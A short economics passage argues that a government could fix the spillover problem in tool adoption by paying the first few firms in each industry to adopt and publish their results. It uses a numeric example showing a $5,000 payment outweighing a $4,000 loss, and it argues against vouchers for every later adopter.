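A government could correct the spillover problem without subsidising every buyer, by paying the first few firms in each industry to adopt a tool and publish their settings, costs and failures. In the earlier example, a $5,000 payment would turn the first firm's $4,000 loss into a small gain and save the rival $30,000. Vouchers for every later adopter would mostly go to firms whose experience would teach others nothing new.
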